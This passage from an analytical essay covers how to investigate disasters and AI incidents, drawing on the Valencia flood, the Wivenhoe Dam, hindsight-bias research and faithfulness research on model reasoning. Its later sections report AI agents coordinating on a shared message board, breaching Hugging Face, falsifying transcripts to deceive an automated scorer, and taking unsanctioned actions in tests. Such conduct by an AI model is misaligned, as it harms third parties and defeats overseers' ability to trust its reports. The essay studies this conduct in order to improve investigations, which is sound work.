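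Privacy matters most when an agent has been working for the public, because its logs may contain medical questions, legal documents or passwords. Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs in the incident report and letting investigators request fuller versions, with anonymous codes in place of users' names. Some business customers have agreements that the developer will store nothing by default, and this may make a full investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues suggest strictly limiting who qualifies for these agreements, which seems reasonable for a chatbot and even more so for an agent that can act on other people's systems.

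Users' privacy is a much weaker reason to delete records of internal tests. The Hugging Face transcripts recorded agents working on test problems, not customers' conversations. The transcripts may still contain personal data or credentials taken from the victims, which investigators would have to protect. The NTSB handles a similar problem by keeping cockpit voice recordings private and publishing a transcript of the relevant parts.

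### Evidence that readers never see

Even when investigators have seen the evidence, the public may get only their opinion of it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. The three METR researchers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without access to the underlying records, and Anthropic could have cut any part of their review or stopped its publication.

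Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider who read only the public report could therefore have judged the company's safeguards too favourably.

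To its credit, Anthropic made no redactions to the review, and the researchers say they changed none of their conclusions. The public therefore learned that the missing examples mattered, but readers still can't judge how serious those examples were. The House committee on Katrina was in a worse position because it could not say what the withheld emails would have changed.

METR got much better access for a later study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks on the work, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Under the terms in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR could disclose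 whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. The same terms would be a good minimum for incident reports, because they stop a company from quietly removing the basis for a conclusion.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field cannot develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so two competent reviewers could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. This is a stronger argument for publishing the evidence than general distrust of companies, because it applies even when the company and the reviewers are honest.

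Some details should stay private, such as working attack methods and victims' passwords. A company could give the full file, including those details, to a second group of investigators, who would publish whether they agreed with the first group's conclusions. Everything else should be published with the report, including the dates of alerts, the decisions staff made and enough of the transcripts for other researchers to test the explanation.

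## Reconstructing who knew what and when

Once investigators have the records, they still have to work out what each person knew when it mattered. The time on an email shows when someone sent it, which may be long before anyone read it. By the time an inquiry starts, the people involved have usually compared memories, read the logs and settled on an explanation. A careful reconstruction has four steps:

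1. Collect the traces that people and machines left at the time, such as gauge readings, emails, call records, camera footage and log entries. Keep later statements and reports separate from them.
2. Align the clocks, so that events from different sources fall in the right order.
3. For each person who could have acted, list the information that had reached them, the options open to them and the authority they held.
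4. Mark the gaps and conflicts, and leave them marked until evidence resolves them.

To align two clocks, investigators look for an event that both recorded. After an air crash, for example, they can match the cockpit voice recorder to the flight data recorder because both register when a pilot presses the button to transmit. Skipping this step can cause large errors. Spain had put its clocks back two days before the Valencia flood, so any device still on summer time was an hour fast. Computer logs often use Coordinated Universal Time, which in summer is seven hours ahead of San Francisco. An alert there at six in the evening on 27 June would be dated 28 June in such a log.

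The third step separates knowledge from authority because different people often have them. Someone who knew about the danger may have had no power to send a warning, while the person with that power was attending to something else.

### Valencia, 29 October 2024

Many of the victims in Valencia died along the Poyo ravine, which is dry for most of the year and runs through several towns south of the city. The table traces the information about the ravine through the afternoon and evening, with flows in cubic metres per second.

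| Time | What happened | Who had the information | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:20 | The regional emergency centre alerted councils along the ravine, where the flow had reached 264 | Emergency centre and councils | Watch the ravine and prepare |
| About 13:00 | Carlos Mazón, the regional president, said the storm should weaken by about 18:00 | The public | Change plans, or carry on as normal |
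| 16:13 | The river authority emailed the emergency centre that the flow had dropped to 28.7 | Emergency centre | Keep checking the gauge |
| 17:00 | An emergency meeting opened under Salomé Pradas, the regional interior minister | Pradas and senior officials | Send an alert to mobile phones |
| 17:37 | Pradas and Mazón spoke by phone | Mazón | Join the meeting or press for an alert |
| 18:43 | The river authority emailed that the flow had reached 1,686 | Emergency centre | Warn the towns downstream |
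| 18:55 | The gauge recorded 2,282, its last reading before the flood destroyed it | River authority | Tell the meeting |
| About 19:10 | Catarroja's council issued its own public warning | Council and residents | Warn one town |
| 20:11 | The regional government's mobile alert told people to avoid travelling in the province | Anyone with a working phone nearby | Stay put, if they were somewhere safe |

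The biggest gap is the two and a half hours between the river authority's emails of 16:13 and 18:43. The regional government called this an information blackout and blamed the river authority, which replied that its gauge readings were public throughout. Both points are fair. An email is much harder to miss than a number on a website, but an emergency centre that has already issued an alert for a ravine should keep checking its gauge readings. Residents of Chiva, upstream, were also calling the emergency number during those hours. Even if the region's complaint is right, it doesn't explain the further 88 minutes between the second email and the mobile alert.

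The table cannot show who read the 18:43 email, or when. Officials at the meeting also feared that the Forata dam, on another river, might fail. An investigating judge in Catarroja is still working out what happened at the meeting. *La jueza de la dana investiga la reunión fallida* (Marco, 2026) reports that the judge is examining a failed meeting that the regional government had called to warn of the risk at Forata.

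Records and testimony have corrected the official accounts of where Mazón was. His office first said he joined the emergency meeting at about 19:00. He later acknowledged arriving at 20:28, seventeen minutes after the alert. He had been at lunch with a journalist, Maribel Vilaplana, who told the judge that they left the restaurant at about 18:45. A receipt showed that her car left a nearby car park at 19:47. Call records showed that Mazón took no calls between 18:57 and 19:34, just after the river authority reported the surge. *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (Marco, 2026) reports that the court's investigation has contradicted the former president's version of events.

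The call records show that Pradas and Mazón spoke at 17:37 but not what she told him, and a period without calls doesn't show that he knew nothing. Investigators need testimony to find out what people said, and they can use the call records to check whether that testimony is possible.

Catarroja's warning is the best evidence that someone could have alerted the public earlier. The council had far fewer staff than the regional government and no access to the mobile alert, yet it warned its residents about an hour sooner. The mayor, Lorena Silvent, told the judge that the emergency services never called her, and that she was incredulous when the mobile alert arrived while people were still rescuing residents (Marco, *La alcaldesa de Catarroja relata a la jueza de la dana*, 2026). Her council could see the water, and its warning does not prove that the officials in the meeting knew what she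 knew. But it makes it hard to argue that nobody could have known enough to warn anyone before eight.

The judge has refused to open speculative investigations into the mayors of the flooded towns, because they had no legal duty to act as guarantors of public safety in the emergency. An investigator using the column for authority would, like the judge, look at the people who controlled the mobile alert.

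### The Wivenhoe Dam engineers

In Valencia, investigators could check later accounts against phones, receipts and cameras. Checking what someone was thinking is much harder. After the Queensland floods of January 2011, investigators spent more than a year trying to do so. They and the courts that later heard the case never fully agreed.

Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, stores drinking water and holds back floods. During the flood, four engineers took turns deciding how far to open its gates. Their operating manual set out four strategies. Under W1 they tried to keep low rural bridges open, and W2 was a transition. Under W3 their main aim was to protect urban areas, and under W4 it was to stop the dam from failing. They were supposed to leave W1 once the lake was likely to rise above 68.5 metres, and to adopt W4 if it was likely to rise above 74 metres.

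The lake passed 68.5 metres at about 8 a.m. on Saturday 8 January. On Tuesday 11 January, after extreme rain, the engineers moved to W4 and eventually released about 7,500 cubic metres a second. Homes and businesses flooded across Brisbane and Ipswich. According to the Supreme Court of New South Wales' *Judgment Summary* (2019), water from the dam made up 39% to 51% of the peak flow at Moggill, just upstream of central Brisbane.

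Releasing more water on the Saturday and Sunday would have left more room in the lake for Tuesday's rain, but it would have closed bridges. It therefore mattered whether the engineers had switched to protecting the city on Saturday morning. In their official report of 2 March 2011, they wrote that they had moved straight from W1 to W3 at eight on the Saturday morning, exactly when the lake passed the threshold. The commission of inquiry relied on that chronology in its interim report. Four outside experts reviewed the dam's operation, and none questioned the engineers' account.

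On 23 January 2012, *The Australian* newspaper published documents suggesting that the switch had come later. Seqwater, the dam's owner, called the implied allegation of misleading evidence "baseless", according to Water Power Magazine. The commission still held ten more days of hearings that February.

*Advice of John Jerrard QC concerning examination of material* (Jerrard, 2012), a retired appeal judge's later review of the evidence, gives the fullest account of what the commission found. The commission found no mention of W3 in the situation reports and log entries it examined from the weekend. In a situation report at 5:53 pm on Saturday, the senior engineer, Robert Ayre, wrote that the flood "will require" W2, as though that strategy had not yet begun. The March report's appendix of situation reports omitted this one, although another appendix mentioned it. After all four engineers conferred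 on Sunday afternoon, one of them wrote in the log that they were "at the top end of W1 and the bottom end of W2".

The accounts that the engineers wrote after the flood did not agree with one another either:

| Document, with its date in 2011 | Move to W2 | Move to W3 | Move to W4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the manual, 15 January | 08:00, 8 January | About 18:00, 8 January | About 09:00, 11 January |
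| Strategy log, 15 January | About 15:30, 9 January | Between 19:15 and 21:04, 9 January | Between 06:12 and 12:00, 11 January |
| Briefing for the minister, 16 January | By 19:00, 9 January | By 06:30, 10 January | By 08:00, 11 January |
| First draft of the report, 24 January | Between 15:00, 7 January and 14:00, 8 January | Between 19:00, 9 January and 01:00, 10 January | Between 04:00 and 10:00, 11 January |
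| Final report, 2 March | Never | 08:00, 8 January | 08:00, 11 January |

Every version of the report included W2 until 31 January, when John Tibaldi, its main author, sent round a draft without it. He had noticed that the dam released more water that weekend than W2 allowed, and concluded that the engineers must have been using W3. The commission called this reasoning "inherently flawed". Tibaldi had assumed that the engineers followed the manual, then worked out which strategy changes would fit that assumption.

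Even a perfect record of the dam's gates would not have shown whether the engineers meant to follow strategy W1 or W3. W1 allowed releases of up to 1,900 cubic metres a second, and W3 allowed up to 4,000, with no minimum. The actual releases stayed below 1,900 until Monday morning, so they fitted both strategies, and the commission called them "intractably neutral".

The engineers' testimony didn't help much. The commission concluded that another engineer, John Ruffini, was describing what he had learned from the data and Tibaldi's analysis, not what he independently remembered. Ayre said in April 2011 that his Saturday reference to W2 was a mistake, but in February 2012 he said he had been describing a strategy they might need later. The commission concluded that he was willing to invent an explanation. It found that the real move to W3 came at about seven on Sunday evening, and recommended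 that the state's Crime and Misconduct Commission investigate Tibaldi, Ayre and the fourth engineer, Terry Malone.

Jerrard, whom the Crime and Misconduct Commission asked to review the case, found an innocent explanation that the inquiry had missed. The manual's two descriptions of W2 conflicted. According to a flowchart, the engineers should use W2 if the river would stay below 3,500 cubic metres a second at one downstream gauge and 4,000 at another, which it would have done on the Saturday. The definition four pages later also required them to keep the river below its natural peak, the flow it would have reached without the dam's releases. That peak was only 530 at the first gauge. To comply, they would have had to cut releases from around 1,000 to between 80 and 153, far too little to empty the flood storage in the seven days the manual allowed.

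An engineer who read the flowchart could therefore honestly believe the dam had been in W2, then change his mind when he reached the definition. Jerrard found no evidence of a crime or official misconduct, and the Crime and Misconduct Commission took no further action. That cleared the engineers of giving dishonest accounts, but the commission noted that it had not considered whether their handling of the gates was an offence, because the inquiry had not criticised the decision to adopt W4.

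Jerrard's explanation accounts well for why W2 disappeared from the drafts, but less well for the earlier documents, which put the start of W2 anywhere from Saturday morning to Sunday evening. Jerrard also observed that the engineers had run the dam that weekend with "little or no regard to strategy choices", while paying attention to the manual's broader aims. This is probably the best explanation. If nobody chose a strategy on Saturday morning, there was no correct answer about which one they chose, and the documents differed because they contained guesses.

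The civil courts then spent years examining the same weekend. About 6,870 people and businesses sued in New South Wales, apparently because Queensland had no suitable class action law when the case began. In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the trial judge, Robert Beech-Jones, held that the engineers had been negligent. He had not read the commission's report, but he was as sceptical of the engineers' testimony as the commission had been. Malone accepted in cross-examination that he couldn't remember how he had interpreted the manual during the flood. The judge accepted Tibaldi's and Ayre's evidence on disputed points only where independent evidence supported it.

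Beech-Jones was also more confident than the commission about what the gate operations showed. He found the operations up to Sunday consistent only with W1, because the engineers had always held releases below the level that would submerge the next bridge. This was a better use of the data than comparing releases with the limits for each strategy. A single release could fit W1 or W3, but repeatedly keeping releases just below the level that would submerge a bridge suggested that the engineers were trying to protect the bridges.

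In September 2021 an appeal court reversed the judgment against Seqwater. According to the claimants' law firm, Maurice Blackburn, the appeal judges applied a more lenient standard, under which Seqwater, as a public authority, was liable only if its conduct fell outside the range of reasonably available options. They also read the manual differently from the trial judge, who had accepted that the engineers should predict the lake's height as if they would release no water. That assumption pushed them towards the higher strategies sooner. The appeal judges held that the engineers could take planned releases into account.

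InDaily Queensland's *Dam devastation* (2022) reported that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal in April 2022. By then the state government and SunWater, a contractor that employed Ayre, had settled their share of the claim for A$440 million, according to Lawyerly. Two defendants therefore paid victims compensation over the same operations for which a court had found the third not liable.

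These results are compatible, because an engineer can fail to choose a strategy, write a misleading report without being dishonest, and still act within the range that the law allows a public authority. The final legal outcome does not make the March report's chronology accurate.

An account written afterwards can be good evidence of what its author believed while writing it, and its drafts can show how that belief changed, but it is not evidence of what anyone thought during the events it describes. Investigators should therefore keep the drafts and interview people separately before showing them the data or each other's statements. Organisations can help by recording their reasons as they make decisions. The commission recommended that Seqwater keep an accurate record of the reasons for key decisions. Jerrard thought a great deal of time could have been saved if Ayre had declared and recorded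 an overall strategy.

### The same method inside an AI company

The public evidence about the Hugging Face breach has a very similar problem. It is fairly clear what OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the agents' message board on 27 June 2026, when they advised that the test did not need to stop. Their options included stopping the test, cutting off the internal service or calling in someone more senior.

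It is unclear how much authority they had. "Advised" suggests that someone else could have overruled them, but OpenAI has not said what that person's role was or what that person heard. Their reasoning is also unknown. They may have thought the message board was harmless, or believed that someone else was dealing with it. Their messages from that day would be better evidence than any explanation they give now, after months of news coverage about what the agents did next.

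### A model's written reasoning as testimony

The written reasoning in an AI agent's transcript is a kind of evidence that the Brisbane engineers did not leave. It was written during the event, so it resembles the engineers' log more than their March report, but it may still be inaccurate.

Researchers call a model's reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In one common test, they ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time. Someone reading only the reasoning transcripts would usually have missed the hint's influence.

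Models can also invent reasons to fit a conclusion. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes Anthropic's study of the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which found cases where the model made up plausible reasoning to support an answer it had been given. The fabrication was visible in the model's internal computation but not in its text. Tibaldi made a similar mistake when he began with the conclusion and worked out the steps that would lead to it.

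Other research gives investigators more reason to trust a model's written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two 2025 studies which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. For example, a model that cannot do a long multiplication in one step has to write down the intermediate results. A model can answer an easy question without writing anything, so any reasoning it does write may be for show. The same paper cites a 2026 study that called some reasoning "performative" because models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

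*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tests a model's written reasoning in two ways. The first test is whether the reasoning contains enough information to produce the answer. The second is whether the model needed that reasoning, or whether the prompt could have influenced the answer directly. Reasoning that passes only the first test could be a justification added afterwards.

This suggests that, when investigating an AI incident, an agent's written reasoning is better evidence of its plans than of its motives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days and divided tasks among themselves, which would have been very hard without writing the plan down. But an agent's decision to join in could have had causes that it never wrote down. METR's conclusion about the agents' motive is persuasive mainly because the agents' conduct supports it.

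Investigators should also consider who the agent expected to read its words. Some of the Hugging Face agents falsified their transcripts to deceive an automated scorer. Private notes, and messages that other agents acted on, are therefore useful checks on the reasoning.

The model's later explanation of why it acted deserves much less weight. The model can read its transcript and suggest a reason, but it may be doing what the engineers did with their data. The suggested reason may be worth testing, but investigators shouldn't treat it as established.

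Most of this research concerns short questions with known answers, and it may not fully carry over to agents that work for days. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work showing that faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model. An investigator therefore can't use a published figure for one model on exam questions to decide how far to believe another model in a particular transcript.

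### Running the model again

Flood investigators can test a causal claim only by simulating a different course of events. In the Wivenhoe trial, Ronald Christensen, an American engineer, presented ten simulations of other ways to operate the dams, and the defendants' lawyers cross-examined him for 22 days. The judge accepted three of the simulations and used the one that started earliest, on 2 January 2011, to decide whether better operations would have kept a sports shop in Brisbane dry. The simulations could show where the water would have gone if the engineers had opened the gates sooner, but not what the engineers would have done if, for instance, the manual had been clearer. That can't be tested, because the four engineers can't make their decisions again without knowing what followed.

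Investigators can return an AI model to its state before an incident, because its weights do not change when it carries out a task and a saved copy starts with no memory of what happened. They can then give it the same instructions and tools, change one condition and see whether it behaves differently.

One such experiment could help resolve the disagreement over the Hugging Face agents' motive. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions, while METR says they mainly wanted to know how the scoring worked. Investigators could run some groups of agents under the original conditions and convincingly assure others that only the final answer counted and nobody would check how they got it. If METR is right, attacks should become much rarer in the second set, whereas if OpenAI is right, agents without a solution should keep looking for one.

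Investigators can also test the written reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four methods that researchers have used:

- make the model answer before it has reasoned, and see whether the answer changes;
- put a mistake into the reasoning, and see whether the model follows it;
- reword the reasoning without changing its meaning;
- replace the reasoning with meaningless filler.

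If a model gives the same answer after researchers insert a mistake into its written reasoning or replace that reasoning with filler, it probably wasn't relying on what it wrote. *Position* (2026) describes a method closer to what an investigator needs. Researchers change the factors in the prompt that the model called decisive and check whether its behaviour changes accordingly. For example, if an agent wrote that it attacked a server because its task was impossible, they could give it a task it can solve. If it still attacks, it had some other reason, at least in part.

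Investigators need a working copy of the model, its original set-up, and an environment with no connection to the real internet, because they are trying to reproduce dangerous behaviour. They should write down in advance which results would count against their explanation, or they may keep changing the conditions until a result fits it.

They also need enough runs, because a model can behave differently each time under the same conditions. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the UK AI Security Institute's 43 runs. At that rate, ten reruns in a faithful copy of those tests would have about a 90% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. For a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, investigators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If a hundred runs showed no problem, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

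The Hugging Face breach would be harder to reproduce. About 1,200 agents shared one message board and influenced each other, so investigators could not treat them as 1,200 separate trials. They would have to rerun whole groups several times for each condition, which could take a lot of computing power. They would also need a convincing imitation of Hugging Face, and the agents might detect that it was fake.

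That last problem is the most likely to mislead, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it did during the incident, and investigators could wrongly conclude that the condition they changed caused the incident. Comparing every changed run with runs under the original conditions helps, because a fault in the copy should affect both. If the agents no longer attack under the original conditions, the copy has probably failed, and investigators should not treat the result as reassurance about the model.

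A successful rerun can show that a condition makes an attack more likely, but not that the condition was decisive in one agent's case, especially if several causes were present and any one of them would have been enough. Investigators still need messages, tickets and interviews to explain the staff's decisions.

The most important experiment for investigating the July breach would be to rerun the main research model, which was behind most of the attack. Nobody can do this while the model remains encrypted. Investigators could still rerun GPT-5.6 Sol, but its behaviour would be weak evidence about the research model.

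## Judging past decisions without hindsight bias

After investigators establish what someone knew and could have done, they still have to decide whether that person chose reasonably. Two biases make this harder. Hindsight bias is judging an outcome to have been more foreseeable than it was because you know it happened. A reviewer with this bias thinks OpenAI's on-call staff should have seen the Hugging Face breach coming. Outcome bias is judging a decision by its result instead of the information available at the time. A reviewer who accepts that the staff couldn't have foreseen the breach might still think less of their decision because it ended badly.

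### How knowing the outcome changes judgement

Research on hindsight bias largely goes back to a 1975 paper by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, which a medical journal later reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Fischhoff asked students to read a short passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read how the event had ended, but each group read a different ending, so at least three of the endings were false.

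Students who read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who believed the British had won gave it 57%. The average estimate for a Gurkha victory rose from 21% to 38% among students who believed the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across several events. In every one, people who were given an outcome rated it as more likely than those who weren't, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

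The ending also changed which facts the students thought important. According to the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this fact 5.8 out of 7, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Fischhoff quotes Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." People writing an inquiry report can make the students' mistake by picking out the facts that pointed to the disaster and leaving out those that pointed elsewhere.

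In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who knew the ending to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still overestimated how much they would have foreseen. Members of an inquiry have a very similar task, and the result suggests that they can't do it just by trying.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat this work, with mixed results. In 2021 Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a moderate effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Two other teams, in 2024 and 2025, failed to reproduce the bias. The effect is probably real, because a 2004 meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues found an average of 0.39 standard deviations across 95 studies. An effect of that size will push many judgements in the wrong direction, but criticism made after a disaster can still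 be valid.

In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey ran five studies of outcome bias. They described medical decisions and gambles to students, and made clear that the students had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. In one case, a doctor operated on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of such patients died from the operation. The students rated decisions as better when they turned out well, even though they said, when asked, that outcomes should not affect their ratings. A 2023 replication with 692 people found the same bias.

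Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) describes an experiment in which 76 Stanford students each watched a slide show with a half-hour recording about a city with a new drawbridge. The city could pay an operator $100,000 a year to watch the bridge in winter and raise it if ice or debris threatened to block the river. A flood would cause $1 million in damage, so the operator was worth the money only if the annual risk of a preventable flood exceeded 10%.

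One group acted as a planning committee deciding whether to hire the operator. The other two acted as jurors in a case where the city had not hired one and a flood had damaged a bakery. All three groups heard nearly identical testimony.

| What the participants had to decide | Number of participants | Share in favour of the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to hire an operator, before any flood | 25 | 24% |
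| Whether the city was liable, after a flood | 26 | 58% |
| The same, with a warning about hindsight | 25 | 56% |

The judge in the recording warned the last group that hindsight is always perfect and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently, but this had almost no effect. Across both jury groups, 57% thought the city should have taken a precaution that three-quarters of the planners had rejected.

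The evidence in the recording favours the planners. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, about 8%. Even if it had flooded in all five, the risk would have been below the 10% limit. The new bridge added a danger that the old records could not show, so the jurors were not plainly wrong. But the flood itself gave them no good reason to be so much more confident than the planners.

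The experiment was limited because the jurors were students who decided alone, and because a trial may encourage people to look for someone to blame. But Kamin and Rachlinski cite studies that found hindsight bias in surgeons and other doctors too, so professional experience is unlikely to remove it.

### When a warning is worth its cost

The 10% limit in the drawbridge case is an example of a general rule. Judge Learned Hand stated it for American negligence law in 1947, and meteorologists have used a version since at least the 1950s. Let C be the cost of a warning and L the loss it would avoid if the disaster came. If the probability of disaster is p, the average loss from staying silent is p × L, so an official should warn whenever p × L is greater than C, which is the same as p being greater than C/L.

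Suppose a storm warning costs a region 2 million in lost work and closed roads, and would avoid 100 million in losses if the storm struck. A warning is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a strike is above 2% (2 divided by 100). Suppose also that 100 storms approach over the years, each with a 5% chance of striking. If the region warns every time, the warnings cost 200 million and avoid about 500 million in losses, but about 95 of them are false alarms. A reviewer who saw only the false alarms might think the forecasters were incompetent, although they had followed the best policy.

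The rule also lets investigators criticise decisions that ended well. An official in this region who ignores a 10% risk has made a mistake, even though nothing will happen nine times out of ten, while staying silent at a 1% risk is correct even if the storm comes.

False alarms do further harm if people stop heeding warnings. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings had been false. If each false alarm in the example did another 1 million of damage by reducing public trust, the threshold would rise to about 3%, which is still very low.

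Officials can often take a cheaper step than a full warning. If advice to stay off the roads costs 200,000 and would avoid 20 million in losses, it makes sense once the risk reaches 1%. So an inquiry should compare every option the official had, not just a full warning and silence. It also has to put some value on lives, so estimating L takes ethical judgment as well as accounting.

### The October 1987 storm

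Michael Fish, a television forecaster, made the best-known remark about the storm of 15–16 October 1987 when he told viewers at lunchtime on the 15th that no hurricane was on its way. In the same broadcast he said that it would become very windy, with most of the strong winds over Spain and France. Hardly anyone remembers that forecast, and few people would remember the remark about the hurricane if the storm had stayed in the Channel.

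The computer models had given forecasters mixed information. Four or five days ahead, the Met Office expected severe weather over much of the country. Later model runs moved the worst of it south, so that it would only brush England's south coast. The Met Office issued gale warnings for ships in the Channel on the morning of the 15th, but its forecasts for land that evening focused on heavy rain. Winds as strong as those that followed reach south-east England only about once in 200 years, which gave forecasters another reason to doubt that they were coming.

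Forecasters can now measure such doubt better by running a model many times from slightly different starting conditions. If a storm appears in ten of fifty runs, its chance is roughly 20%. Major forecasting centres began doing this routinely only in 1992. Scientists at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts later applied the method to the 1987 storm, using fifty runs that started nearly three days before it struck. Some runs produced a violent storm near southern England, while others produced nothing remarkable.

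This research makes the Met Office's failure to predict the storm with confidence largely excusable, but it doesn't show that the forecasters were right to stay silent about the risk. With a warning threshold of 2%, one run out of fifty showing a violent storm would justify a warning. The forecasters of 1987 couldn't count runs this way, but they had several days of conflicting model runs, and they could have told the public that the forecast was uncertain.

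A warning would have prevented only part of the damage. The storm blew down about 15 million trees, which no forecast could have saved, and it struck at night, when most people were already indoors. The right value of L was therefore much smaller than the total loss. But a sentence in the evening forecast about possible damaging winds inland would have had little downside, so it was probably worth including even if such winds were unlikely. The reviews commissioned after the storm were right to seek better observations and models, but the forecasters could have described their uncertainty with the tools they already had.

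### Four ways to reduce the bias

Hindsight bias also makes it harder to prevent the next disaster. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes it as a form of overconfidence in which people underestimate how much they have to learn. If investigators decide a failure was obvious, they may recommend that staff pay more attention when staff needed better information.

Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*, note that methods for reducing bias have worked in various fields. But Kamin and Rachlinski reviewed experiments in which researchers told people to try harder, paid them for unbiased answers or warned them about the bias. None of these helped, so investigators have to change how they review a decision.

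**Inquiries should count all comparable alerts.** The alert that preceded a disaster shows little by itself about how worried staff should have been. If a monitoring tool raised 200 similar alerts in a year and one led to serious harm, the risk per alert was 0.5%. If it raised only ten, the risk was 10%. The result depends on which alerts count as similar. Anthropic's search for break-ins flagged 9.2 million transcripts and confirmed only four incidents, so nobody could reasonably have treated every flag as an emergency.

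**Reviewers who don't know the outcome can reduce hindsight bias.** The planners in the drawbridge experiment didn't know the outcome, and the gap between 24% and 57% suggests how much difference that can make. Kamin and Rachlinski thought that hiding the outcome might be the only way to remove the bias completely, but they noted that a jury usually knows an accident happened, because otherwise there would be no trial. An inquiry has more freedom than a court, so it can give outside specialists the file as it stood before the disaster, mixed with files from cases that ended harmlessly, and ask what they would have done.

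**Investigators should write down the standard before judging a decision.** This stops them from inventing a stricter rule to fit the disaster, but the evidence that it reduces hindsight bias is weak. In an essay on preregistration (recording a research plan before seeing the results), Rubin discusses a study by Blank and colleagues of 351 people presenting research at conferences. Whether they had preregistered had essentially no relation to how far they later said they had expected their results (a correlation of −0.01). The drawbridge jurors also had a written standard of 10%, but they still showed hindsight bias because they could raise their estimate of the risk. Most participants' estimates clustered on one side of 10% or the other, which suggests that some may have chosen a verdict first and then a number to match. Reviewers should therefore estimate the probability before they see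 the threshold.

In the experiments that partly reduced the bias, people had to give reasons why events might have turned out differently, or list facts that supported other outcomes. The drawbridge jurors only had to think about alternatives, which may be why the instruction failed. Investigators should write down each action that staff could have taken, what downsides it would have had if the alert had been harmless, and whether it would have prevented the harm if the alert had been serious. Where possible, they should use a simulation or a rerun to test whether the action would have prevented the harm.

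### OpenAI's decision of 27 June

The alert of 27 June began with a scan of OpenAI's research network. Responders traced the scan to the ExploitGym agents, and the on-call staff then advised that the test could continue.

Some of the circumstances favour the staff. A scan is less alarming when it comes from a test of hacking ability, and the staff knew of no victim outside the company. 27 June was a Saturday, so fewer senior colleagues may have been available. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that at first it understood even the Hugging Face breach mainly as a security problem, and only later as the result of models choosing misaligned ways to solve hard tasks. If that was the company's view after the breach, its on-call staff can hardly have had a clearer one beforehand. They may have been looking for an intruder and felt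 relieved to find a test instead.

Other circumstances count against the decision. By the end of their investigation, the staff could explain the scan. They knew that agents which were supposed to work alone were communicating and had found a way through the network. The agents were skilled at breaking into software and were running without the usual filters. The staff could have seen that such agents might reach something they shouldn't, even without predicting an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

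A pause would also probably have caused little disruption, since OpenAI evidently managed without its cyber tests for about two days after the July outage. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a two-day pause cost $1 million and a serious escape would cause $50 million in avoidable harm. The staff should then have paused the test if they thought the chance of such an escape was above 2%.

Whether the chance was that high depends heavily on figures that OpenAI did not give in its two accounts of 26 August:

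| Missing information | Why it matters | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| The number of similar alerts before 27 June, and how many were harmless | Gives a starting estimate of the risk | Nothing |
| The cost of stopping the test | Gives C | Nothing |
| The harm that staff thought the agents could do | Gives L | Nothing |
| The rule for stopping a test in June | Gives the standard that staff had to meet | Only the rule it adopted later |
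| Whether responders knew what a team had seen in May | Shows whether they thought this was a first case or a repeat | Nothing |

The number of comparable cases OpenAI had seen could change the verdict. If two out of 300 had become serious, the risk would be about 0.7% and the decision would be defensible under the assumed costs. If it were two out of 30, the risk would be nearly 7%. The comparison should include only cases in which responders had already confirmed that agents were coordinating without permission and moving through the network, not every network scan. There may have been very few of these, in which case the May observation deserves a lot of weight.

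A blind review would also help. Security specialists would now recognise the case immediately, but investigators could disguise its details and mix it in with twenty others. In future, it would be better for a second team to review a random sample of closed alerts within a week, before anyone can know how they turned out. A review of the 27 June decision by 4 July would have taken a few hours and come before the breach.

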